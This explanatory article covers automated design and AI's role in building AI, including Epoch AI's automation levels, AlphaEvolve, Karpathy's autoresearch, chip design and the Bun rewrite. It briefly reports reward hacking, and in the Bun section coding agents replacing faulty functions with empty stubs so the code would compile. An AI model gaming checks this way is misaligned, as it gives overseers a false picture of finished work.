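# Can AI systems design complex artifacts or themselves? Automated design and the human role in building AI

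## What it means for an AI system to design something

Automated design is the use of computer programs to work out what a new thing, such as a chip, a piece of software or a molecule, should be like. To design something is to specify it before it exists, in a way that meets stated requirements. Engineers have used computers for parts of this work for decades, mostly for calculating and drawing. Large language models widened the range of design work that computers can do. These are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to continue any text they are given. Recent ones can write working code, so a person can now ask for a design in plain words and often get one that runs.

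A language model is a product of code, data and hardware, and AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held on this practice in July 2025. The report traces interest in the practice to I. J. Good, a contemporary of Alan Turing who wrote in 1964 that a smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Some observers think the companies' work is the start of the process Good described, while others compare it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

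Part of the disagreement is about the word "design". *The O\*NET Work-Activity Taxonomy for Knowledge Work Agents*, which sorts the job tasks in a US occupational database into 18 activities, defines design as specifying "a system, plan, artifact, or service to satisfy a goal". Under this definition, the goal exists before the designer starts. An architect who works from a client's brief still designs the house, but someone has to write the brief. No client knows quite what to ask for in a new kind of machine, so writing the brief may be most of the job.

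### Five steps, with one small program

Suppose a local newspaper's website loads slowly because the photographers upload enormous files, and the editor wants a program that shrinks the pictures.

She starts by setting the goal, which means deciding what to achieve and what will count as success. She might decide that pages should open within two seconds on a cheap phone and that readers should still be able to recognise the faces. She could instead have chosen to lower storage bills, or paid for a faster server and left the pictures alone.

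Next, somebody proposes a candidate, which here is to cut every picture to 1,200 pixels across and save it in a compressed format. Somebody then builds it, which for a program means writing the code. To test it, the programmer runs the code on five hundred old pictures, times the pages and looks at a sample of the results. The evaluator is whatever scores the results, such as a stopwatch, a test program or the editor's judgement. The choice of evaluator matters a lot, because a stopwatch alone would give a perfect score to a program that swaps every photograph for a grey square. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task.

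The last step is to decide what to do next. Suppose the faces look fine but the weather maps are badly blurred. The programmer can propose a separate treatment for maps, look for a bug in the code, or release the program anyway because few readers open the maps. Or the editor can return to the original goal and decide that two seconds was the wrong target. Designers usually repeat these steps many times, and their goal may change along the way.

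An editor in 2026 could have an agent pick the method, write the program and test it against her requirements. A language model by itself only produces text, but an agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write code, run it and act on the results. The code, prompts, tools and memory around the model make up the scaffold. The model's own ability comes from its weights, the numbers in its neural network that training adjusts. Few people would object to saying that the agent designed the program, even though the editor asked for it and set the two-second limit. The same division of labour becomes contentious when the agent is designing the next language model.

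### How companies make a frontier model

People specify a network, a body of data and a training procedure, and training then produces the model's weights, which nobody writes by hand. Designing a model therefore means designing the process that makes it. The newspaper's programmer can test an idea in a minute, but someone with an idea about training usually has to train something to find out whether it works. That takes compute, meaning chips and the hours they run.

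Building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, begins with pre-training. The network predicts what comes next in a very large body of text and other data, and the training program adjusts the weights a little after each batch of errors. Researchers choose the shape of the network and the mix of data. Engineers write the software that spreads the job over thousands of chips, and others watch the run, because a fault that goes unnoticed for a day wastes a day of the data centre's computing time. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an effort to record what AI developers disclose, lists five sources of training data for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models: web crawling, the company's own products, licences, human annotators, and synthetic data, which models produce.

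A network fresh from pre-training can continue a text but is not much use as an assistant. In post-training, people prepare it for use by showing it examples of good answers and by setting up tasks with an evaluator, so that reinforcement learning can strengthen whatever behaviour scores well. This stage needs people to write examples, compare answers and build tasks, and chips on which the model can attempt those tasks repeatedly. Developers already use models for some of the judging. Toner and colleagues describe them doing so at massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions.

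Evaluation happens during training and increases before release. Staff and outside testers test the model on coding, mathematics and science, look for dangerous abilities, and try to make it misbehave. Someone then has to decide whether to release it. The last stage is deployment, which means running the finished model for its users. Every answer uses chip time, so deployment requires many machines and a group of engineers to keep the service running.

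The four stages also need a company to support them. Toner and colleagues list raising money, hiring, buying or renting hardware, and managing office space among the functions on which AI research depends. *AI in 2030*, a forecast by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, treats investment, hardware and energy as inputs that must grow along with compute and data for current trends to continue. According to a November 2026 summary among Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

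A new idea goes through several steps before it becomes part of an AI model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company uses agents internally, lists them: researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, write the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the successful ideas to a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest.

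### Epoch AI's phases and automation levels

The stages are a poor guide to how much of the work AI does, because the same kinds of work turn up in all of them. For example, people write experiment code for both pre-training and post-training. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, therefore sorts the work by kind. It lists over sixty tasks at a frontier AI company and groups them in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

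If a laboratory suspects its model is weak at chemistry, "decide" covers whether the subject deserves three researchers and a share of the chips. "Design" covers the plan, such as training two small models that are alike except that one gets extra chemistry text in place of something else. "Build" covers assembling that text and writing the code. "Run" covers the training, and Epoch AI divides this category into monitoring runs, keeping the hardware working and keeping the public service reliable. "Analyze" covers working out whether a better score comes from knowing more chemistry or from practice on questions that resemble the test. "Communicate" covers reporting the result to the people in charge of the big training run, who may have a dozen other proposals to consider.

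Epoch AI's phases correspond fairly well to the five steps of design. "Decide" covers both setting the goal and choosing what to do next, since it includes what to continue as well as what to start. "Run" and "analyze" together make up the test. "Communicate" has no counterpart in the newspaper example, where two people could settle everything in person. The "design" phase is much narrower than design as a whole, since it covers only research ideas and engineering specifications.

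These phases take very different amounts of time. In the 2024 interviews for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, researchers described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which forming hypotheses is fast and implementation is slow, though both are crucial. Toner and colleagues similarly distinguish the tasks of research scientists (coming up with hypotheses, interpreting odd results, allocating compute) from those of research engineers (writing the code, fixing bugs, watching runs). An AI system that took over only implementation could therefore account for most of the hours in a laboratory while researchers still chose the ideas. Any percentage for "the share of AI research that AI does" depends on whether it is measured in hours, tasks or decisions.

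Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Its page gives only the numbers. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic uses the scale with the labels AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". The right-hand column below applies the levels to one invented case.

| Level | Epoch AI's description, shortened | A training run has crashed overnight |
|---|---|---|
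| AL0 | AI adds nothing | An engineer reads the logs and finds the fault on her own |
| AL1 | Marginal: now and then handy for lookups or brainstorming | She asks a chatbot what one error code means |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while the human mostly drives and reviews everything | She pastes in the log, the model picks out suspicious lines, and she checks them and writes the repair |
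| AL3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction | An agent writes the diagnostic scripts and a draft repair, while she chooses what to try and joins the pieces |
| AL4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request, while the human supervises and approves | She asks the agent to find the cause and fix it, corrects it once, and approves the result |
| AL5 | Autonomous: end to end, with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the crash, repairs the fault and restarts the run before she gets up |

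*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's own account of AI in its research, describes a real case that looks like AL4. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little instruction, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken a person two to three days.

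Descriptions of the top of the scale differ. In Epoch AI's wording, a task reaches 5 when AI does it end to end, which allows for a person having assigned the task. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, reporting on Anthropic's use of the scale, describes AL5 as a system that also identifies the problem and determines what work it calls for. This is a considerably higher standard because it requires the system to set the goal as well.

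A level also doesn't show how big the task was. Anthropic gives three examples of what its employees take on as they gain experience: repairing a broken export button, finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and deciding what the team should build next quarter. An agent could work at AL4 on any of them. Repairing the button would save somebody an afternoon, while deciding the quarterly plan would mean running the team, subject to approval. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and its list a first attempt. It also concedes that future AI might make progress in ways that look nothing like current human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

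### Three claims that sound alike

People who argue over whether AI can "build itself" are often arguing about different things.

The most modest claim is that AI helps to build AI. This is already true. Toner and colleagues found that frontier companies use their own best models for this work, often before the public can use them. Anthropic's own rating, that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, measures this kind of help. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company does not claim Claude can build its successor independently.

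A much stronger claim is that AI builds a more capable successor when a human orders one. A person might ask for a model that beats the current one at chemistry, is no worse at anything else, and stays within a given budget. The system would then choose the methods, gather the data, run the experiments, train the model and test it, and people would return at the end to accept it or send it back. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as working under human supervision. That falls somewhere between helping and building to order.

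The strongest claim is that an AI system decides, without a human request, that a successor is worth the chips needed to build it, what the new model should do better, and what it should refuse to do. OpenAI reports that for now its people still choose the research goals and which findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up a system, stop work on it or release it.

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". This could mean that the system builds a successor when a person asks for one or, in the strongest reading, that it also decides to build one. Figures on how much code AI writes help show whether AI contributes to development, but they are only weak evidence of whether it could complete a whole project. That people still choose the problems is evidence against the claim that AI decides on its successors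 today, but it leaves open whether AI could build one on request. AI systems could even build a series of ever better models under a single standing order from a person.

One view is that an AI system cannot design its successor, because people supply the goals by deciding whether a new model should exist, what it is for, and what would make it better than the last. On this view, the system remains a capable assistant to the human designers, however much of the coding and testing it does.

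The opposing view is that AI systems will soon design their successors, because they already do much of the work of turning a goal into a finished model and keep taking on harder parts of it. On this view, choosing which problems matter is another skill that AI lacks now but will acquire.

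## How automated search finds designs when the measure of success is fixed

Most successes of automated design so far have the same form. Someone decides on a goal and writes an evaluator that can score any attempt without a person looking at it. A language model proposes a change to the current design, the evaluator scores the changed version, and the computer keeps it if the score is good. The model then sees the designs that did well and proposes more changes. As a procedure:

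1. Score the starting program and put it in an archive.
2. Pick one or more good programs from the archive.
3. Show them to the model, with their scores, and ask for a changed version.
4. Run the changed version and score it.
5. If it works and scores well, add it to the archive. Otherwise throw it away.
6. Go back to step 2 until the time or the money runs out.

The newspaper's picture-shrinking program could go through this loop. The editor would need a score that a computer can calculate, such as the average time a page takes to open, and a rule that automatically rejects any version that blurs faces too much for a face-matching program. The model might try another file format, then a smaller width, then treating maps separately, and nobody would have to look at the failures. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on AI systems that improve themselves, reduces ten kinds of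 system to four lines of code much like these steps. The systems differ in what they change, what judges the results and how open-ended the search is.

### Older versions of the loop

The loop is older than language models. In evolutionary computation, a field that borrows from natural selection, a computer makes random changes to a population of candidate solutions, keeps the best and combines parts of them into new ones. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) places today's systems in this tradition, along with John Koza's 1994 paper on genetic programming, where the candidates were computer programs. Nearly all random changes to code break it, so this kind of search wastes most of its computation.

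Neural architecture search applied the same idea to the layout of neural networks. Researchers listed the options, such as how many layers a network has, how wide they are and what operation each performs, and a search procedure looked for the combination that worked best after training. Hyperparameter optimisation does this for the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change in response to each batch of errors. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes both as searches of a fixed, structured space. A common method is Bayesian optimisation, in which the computer fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next test. Whatever the method, the search can only find combinations of options that someone specified in advance.

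A language model eases both problems. Its changes usually still run, because it has learned from a great deal of working code, and it can write options nobody listed. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, used a language model to rewrite a single function of 10 to 20 lines. It needed millions of proposals, and each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, needs only thousands of proposals, works on files of hundreds of lines and can spend hours on a test, according to a comparison reproduced in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025).

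### AlphaEvolve

The user of AlphaEvolve writes a description of the problem, a starting program, usually a naive one, and an evaluator. In a worked example from Google Cloud, the task is to pack circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Two comment lines in the starting program mark the block of code that the model may rewrite. The evaluator and the check for overlapping circles are outside this block, so the model can propose any packing method but can't change how the method is scored.

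The loop then runs by itself. One component builds prompts from programs in the database. Two of Google's Gemini models answer these prompts. The fast one supplies a wide range of ideas, and the stronger one supplies fewer but better ones. The evaluator runs each new program, and the good ones go into the database.

If the database kept only the top-scoring program, the search would soon produce only small variations on one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve preserves variety. The system can run several separate populations at once. It can also use a method called MAP-Elites, which groups programs by traits such as length or complexity and keeps the best one in each group. A short program with a middling score then survives as long as no other short program scores higher.

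For mathematical problems, Georgiev and colleagues went a step further and had AlphaEvolve design the program that searches for solutions. Suppose the task is to draw 50 points and as many links between them as possible, without forming a triangle or a ring of four. An ordinary search program adds and removes links one at a time and can check millions of drawings quickly, while each call to a language model is slow and expensive. When the model designs the search program, one call can lead to millions of checks. Each candidate program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best drawing so far, and is scored on the best drawing it finds.

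AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 needed by Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) also reports a trial on more than 50 open problems, in which the system matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it in 20% of cases. Georgiev and colleagues, who later tried the system on 67 problems, think human experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with traditional methods. In their view, AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had had time to look for, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

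Google also uses a program produced by AlphaEvolve to help assign jobs to machines in its data centres. The program frees an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, and by May 2025 it had been in use for over a year. AlphaEvolve also sped up a much-used kernel for multiplying large matrices in Gemini's training code by 23%. That cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of it. All these figures are Google's own. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it has slightly sped up the training of its own underlying models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system also took two days to find better rules for what a computer should hold in its fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months.

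A score can rise whether the model had a new idea or only adjusted some numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues looked for the difference in 121 runs of four similar systems, not including AlphaEvolve. Each run had 100 rounds, but the winning program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one, and most of the effort went into dead-end branches. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. The most common edit changed a numerical setting, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise the score.

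Bayesian optimisation then adjusted the numbers in 15 unfinished programs from the mathematical runs, with 24 tests for each program. In 13 cases the result equalled or beat the full run's best score. The language models had contributed the structure of these programs fairly early, and a much simpler tool could have done most of the remaining work.

### Autoresearch and Anthropic's speed test

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, applied a simple version of the loop to training language models. In his autoresearch project, an agent edits one file of code that trains a small model. Each version trains for five minutes, and a fixed program then measures how well the model predicts text that it hasn't seen. The agent bases its next change on the new version if the prediction has improved, and goes back to the old one if it hasn't.

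The agent tried roughly 700 changes in about two days and kept about 20, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), which retells Karpathy's account. The gains added up and carried over to a model with twice as many layers. The time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy had already tuned this code carefully by hand. The method also works outside AI. Willison describes how Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a variant to make the company's template software run 53% faster.

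One programmer objected on Hacker News, a discussion site, that Bayesian optimisation would have found most of autoresearch's changes much faster, since picking a better learning rate doesn't require a language model. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They gave nine methods 24 hours of training time each on Karpathy's task and ran every method three times. Most of the methods could change only 14 settings within fixed limits, such as 4 to 24 for the number of layers. The score was the number of bits the trained model needs per byte of text, where lower is better, and every method started from about 0.991.

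A language model choosing settings from the menu reached 0.9904 at best, which was worse than random guessing (0.9873) and the best classical method (0.9768). The language models did much better when they could rewrite the code freely. Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from early 2026, then reached 0.9770, level with the classical method given the variation between repeats. A combination of Claude and a classical optimiser did best, at 0.9739. The objection is therefore right about settings that can be listed in advance. A language model is more useful for changes that aren't on the list, and newer models may well be better at both.

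Anthropic uses a similar task to compare its models. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up.

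Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a real-world training speed-up. Google's 1% saving on Gemini came from code that experts had already worked on, which is much closer to what a company would face when training its next model. The comparison between Claude models, which all faced the same task, is sounder than the comparison with a person, because Anthropic gives the researcher's hours but doesn't say how long Claude worked or what its attempts cost.

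### How many attempts a success takes

Autoresearch failed about 97% of the time and still produced a better training program. Suppose that a fraction *p* of proposals helps and that each proposal is an independent draw. One proposal fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *N* proposals all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

In autoresearch, about 20 of 700 proposals helped, so the chance *p* that any one proposal would help was about 2.9%. A hundred proposals had a 94% chance of including at least one that helped. On average the agent needed 1/*p* = 35 tests for each improvement, which takes about three hours if a test lasts five minutes and five weeks if it lasts a day.

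| Share of proposals that help | Tests for a 95% chance of one success | If a test takes five minutes | If a test takes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 25 minutes | 5 days |
| 10% | 29 | 2 hours 25 minutes | 29 days |
| 2.9% (autoresearch) | 104 | 8 hours 40 minutes | 104 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 10 days | about 8 years |

The average computing time per success is the computing time of one test divided by *p*. A low success rate is therefore practical only when each test takes little computing time, and a laboratory that has to test ideas on a very large model can't run 35 tests for every improvement. Running the tests in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the total computing time. Karpathy acknowledges this limit. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that the method suits any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate" or that has a more efficient substitute, such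 as training a smaller network. To be useful, improvements found with the substitute must carry over, as Autoresearch's did to the larger model.

A better model raises *p*, but it also costs more per proposal. Georgiev and colleagues compared two language models on one fairly simple problem. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls, but the more expensive one cost 15 to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Running the cheaper model many times was therefore more economical, and it beat the best published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate solutions. If *p* is zero for a given model, the formula gives zero for any number of attempts.

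The formula is too optimistic in two respects. It assumes that *p* stays constant, but *p* falls as the easy improvements run out and, as Pelleriti and colleagues found, models often propose things they have already discarded. It also assumes that the evaluator can tell a real improvement from a lucky score. If one useless change in twenty scored better by chance, about 34 of autoresearch's roughly 680 failures would have been counted as successes, outnumbering the real ones. Retesting the apparent successes catches most of these errors but requires more evaluations.

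A search can also fit its designs too closely to the cases in the test. Some of the tasks in the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied came from programming contests, which have public tests and a hidden set for the final judging. For two of the four systems, this overfitting affected at least 30% of the problems checked.

### What people fixed beforehand

In all these cases, people supplied the starting program. The possible gain depends on that program, so the improvements of 52 times on Anthropic's test and 11% on Karpathy's tuned code are weak evidence of which search was better. The starting program also already works, so even the model's first change can be compared with an existing score.

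People also set the boundaries of the search. An agent in autoresearch may change almost anything in its one file, including the network's layout, but it can't change the training text, the measuring program or the five-minute time limit. The time limit favors networks that learn quickly over ones that start slowly but would end up better.

The instructions also affect what the search finds. On Hacker News, Karpathy described a second round in which he told the agent to look for ideas in another project, modded nanogpt. The agent did a lot of tuning and made some changes to the network's architecture, a few of which helped. The training time fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65.

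A hint greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results when Georgiev and colleagues asked it for the smallest possible Nikodym set. This is a set of points in a *q*-by-*q* grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. (The lines follow a special arithmetic that makes them wrap around the grid.) Without help, AlphaEvolve could leave out only on the order of *q* log *q* points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about *q*^1.5 was possible, which is far more when *q* is large, but they didn't say how. AlphaEvolve immediately got to within a constant factor of that number and later reached it. The researchers also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when used by an expert on the problem.

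The score is often the hardest part to write. It must leave no loopholes for reward hacking, which Georgiev and colleagues ran into several times, and it should also reward partial progress. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Counting the touching pairs would have given no credit for near misses, so the researchers scored the distances between the cylinders instead, which made the search faster and more successful.

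Georgiev and colleagues took, on average, a few hours at most to set up a problem, but the first version of a score may not work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

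## What AI has designed outside AI: chips, software, machines and molecules

Writing the scoring function for a search can take experts months, but in some fields people have already done most of that work for other reasons. A chip company can state exactly what a multiplier circuit must do, and a mature program comes with thousands of tests of correct behaviour. Mechanical engineers usually have fewer such specifications and tests, and biologists searching unknown enzymes have almost none. The best-tested AI designs so far are in chips and software.

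### Google's chip placement and the dispute over it

Chip designers describe what a chip must do in a language that resembles program code. Software then translates this into a list of components and the connections between them. The next step, placement, is deciding where each component goes. A single block of a chip can have hundreds of large components, called macros (mostly memories), and millions of small ones. Long wires slow the signals and waste power, and too many wires in one area leave no room for the rest.

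Google researchers gave this job to reinforcement learning in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), and published a developed version in *Nature* in 2021. The method works as follows:

1. A neural network reads the list of components and connections.
2. It places the macros on a grid, one at a time.
3. A conventional algorithm, which treats the wires as springs, places the small components in clusters.
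4. A program scores the finished layout.
5. Training adjusts the network so that choices that led to good scores become more likely.

In the *Nature* version, the score is

−(wire length + *λ* × congestion + *γ* × density),

where the researchers choose the weights *λ* and *γ*. A computer can calculate this quickly. It is a substitute for the power, speed and area of the chip, which engineers measure with much slower commercial software. The network practises on earlier blocks before it starts on a new one. According to the *Nature* paper, it took under six hours to produce layouts that equalled or beat those of human engineers. In the 2020 experiments, the human layouts came from a production team that had spent several weeks on them with feedback from a commercial tool.

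Critics objected mainly to the other comparisons. One was with simulated annealing, a method from 1983 that moves components at random, keeps every improvement, and accepts some bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck. Chatterjee and colleagues argued in 2022 that Google had used weak versions of the competing methods. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), an academic study, then tested Google's released code against other placement programs. Igor Markov reviewed the evidence in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024 and concluded that Google's method was slower and produced worse layouts than simulated annealing and commercial software. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software.

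Google's researchers replied later that year in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They said the academic team had skipped the practice on earlier blocks, used far less computing power, stopped training too early, and tested on outdated kinds of chip. Google also said it had used the method's layouts in several generations of its AI chips.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Google's chip designs are private and the public test cases are mostly old. Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that they work, but not that they are better than those a well-tuned commercial program would have produced from the same inputs. The title of a 2026 paper, *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, suggests that at least some researchers think the method still falls short of experts.

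### OpenAI's circuit designs

Language models work at an earlier stage of chip design than placement, rewriting the register-transfer level (RTL) code that describes the circuits. OpenAI reports that its work with the chip company AMD improved power, performance and area by up to 14% on circuits for AMD's flagship graphics processor. AMD's engineers had already optimised these circuits heavily. OpenAI equates the gain to a year of normal progress, achieved in under five months.

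People supplied the original circuits and the three measures of quality. The model proposed a rewrite of each circuit, and software from Synopsys estimated the rewrite's power, speed and area and checked that it behaved like the original, which served as the specification.

The "up to" means 14% is the best result, and OpenAI gives neither an average nor separate figures for the three measures. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* notes that OpenAI also hasn't said whether it used unmodified versions of its models. The most convincing part of the account is that AMD has put some of the changes into a design it sent for manufacturing, since a mistake at that stage is very expensive. Other changes are waiting for future versions. AMD also confirmed single-digit percentage gains on parts of its next main processor.

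OpenAI had earlier used its models on Jalapeño, its own chip for running language models. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. The team estimates that the models' changes reduced circuit area by about 13% in one of the chip's main computing units and 10% in another. Exame's *IA da OpenAI encurta semanas de trabalho humano para horas* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2025 that human experts could have found the improvements too, but would have needed about a month.

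Jalapeño as a whole is a less clear case. OpenAI (2026) announced that the chip went from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Tom's Hardware in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that this normally took 18 months to two years in the past. However, OpenAI credits its models with only parts of the design process, and Broadcom, an established chip company, turned the design into silicon. SemiAnalysis, a chip analysis firm that tested Jalapeño together with OpenAI's engineers, accepts that AI sped up the work but also credits heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. Nobody has published a way to separate the effects of these causes.

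The chip also needed further development after the nine months. A second revision reportedly does up to 25% more work per watt than the first. In August 2026, OpenAI was still testing the chip for production, finishing its software and preparing to run it at scale, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026).

OpenAI has also tested whether its models can design a whole processor, though a very small one. It used two open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex, of the kind found in simple devices. In one task, each model received the existing code and had to make the core execute more instructions per second. This rate is the number of instructions finished per clock cycle multiplied by the clock speed, and raising one often lowers the other. For example, a core that finishes 0.5 instructions per cycle at 100 million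 cycles per second executes 50 million instructions per second. A change that raises the instructions per cycle to 0.8 but slows the clock to 60 million cycles per second lowers the rate to 48 million.

In the other task, the model received only written requirements and templates for connecting the core to the rest of the system, and it had to choose the internal structure itself. A design scored zero if it failed a correctness check or took up more than 16 times the area of the original. All five models scored higher when they started from written requirements than when they improved the existing code.

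OpenAI attributes part of this result to the requirements, which left out some features of the original cores, such as performance counters and certain extra instructions. A model that starts afresh can omit these and concentrate on speed, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that the models are better at designing than at editing. The area limit, 16 times the original, is also far looser than any a manufacturer would set. OpenAI gave the score of 1.0 to the fastest design it had observed, so the scores rank the models against one another but don't measure them against a human engineer.

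### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, outside a browser. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves when the program no longer needs it. Bun crashed or leaked memory when its code released memory twice, too early or never. The language Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most of the mistakes that cause such crashes.

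*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner rewrote all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code in Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He was the only engineer and used about 50 workflows in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was reporting on his own employer's product. He also had a version of Claude Fable 5 that the public couldn't yet use.

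Sumner made the main decisions. He chose Rust, decided to convert everything at once, and asked for code that followed the old program closely enough for his team to recognise it. He then spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. After a trial on three files, the agents started on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others reviewed it for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw the new code but not the first agent's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume the code was wrong. Up to 64 agents worked at once.

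None of the code worked at first. The Rust compiler listed about 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through them. Then they ran Bun's test suite, which on one version of Linux has 60,624 tests that make nearly 1.4 million checks. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new version once every test passed on all six platforms and he had checked that the agents hadn't skipped any.

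Few design projects start with such a complete specification. Agents could look up in the Zig code how Bun should handle a broken file name or a half-closed connection. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run on both the old and new versions. In the five years since Sumner wrote Bun's first line, people had decided what it should do, and the agents had to implement those decisions in another language.

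When Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the faulty functions with empty ones, which compile but do nothing. He noticed this because he was reading their output, and he stopped it by changing the instructions. He generally corrected the workflow that had produced a mistake and left the agents to repair the code.

The new version had 19 known regressions, or things that had stopped working. Many came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Zig's "assert" always carries out the instruction inside it, while Rust's "debug_assert!" drops that instruction from the version that users receive. An agent translated the first into the second, so a feature that refreshes web pages during development worked in the developers' version but sometimes failed in the public one. In another case, an agent left a temporary number in the code,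 which cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects had. The test suite had missed both faults.

The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The new version fixes 128 bugs and runs 2% to 5% faster on his tests. About 4% of the Rust code is still in "unsafe" blocks, where the programmer must guarantee some of what the compiler normally checks, and the team expects to reduce this gradually. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, so the new version is certainly in wide use.

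### Mechanical parts

Engineers draw mechanical parts with computer-aided design (CAD) software. Many CAD programs also accept written commands, so a language model can design a part by writing a script. In *Generative AI for CAD Automation*, Kumar and Vardhan (2025) connected language models to FreeCAD, a free CAD program. The user described a part in words, the model wrote a script, FreeCAD ran it, and the model used any error messages to try again. The models did well on simple and moderately complex parts but struggled with highly constrained ones, where many dimensions depend on one another, and needed repeated corrections.

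A script can run without errors and still produce the wrong part. For example, if an engineer asks for an L-shaped bracket with four holes, each 10 millimetres from the nearest edge, a script that puts the holes 10 millimetres from the centre will still run. To catch the mistake, somebody has to measure the finished shape against the request.

*Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (De Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà, 2026) tests seven language models on the same 97 problems. The parts are flat plates with holes, boxes with several features, cylinders with flanges, and L-brackets. All seven models have downloadable weights, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the test is a poor guide to what the best systems can do.

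Even a perfect result on such parts would cover only a small portion of mechanical design. A request that gives the size of a bracket's plate and the position of each hole already contains most of the design, and the rest is closer to drafting. The engineer who wrote the request had to decide what load the bracket should carry, whether to use steel or aluminium, and how a factory would make it. Checking those decisions requires simulating the forces or testing a real bracket under load, which takes far longer than running a script.

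### The ART enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first results from the company's new biology laboratory. CRISPR is a defence system in bacteria that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic named the new enzyme system ART and said Claude had found it with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

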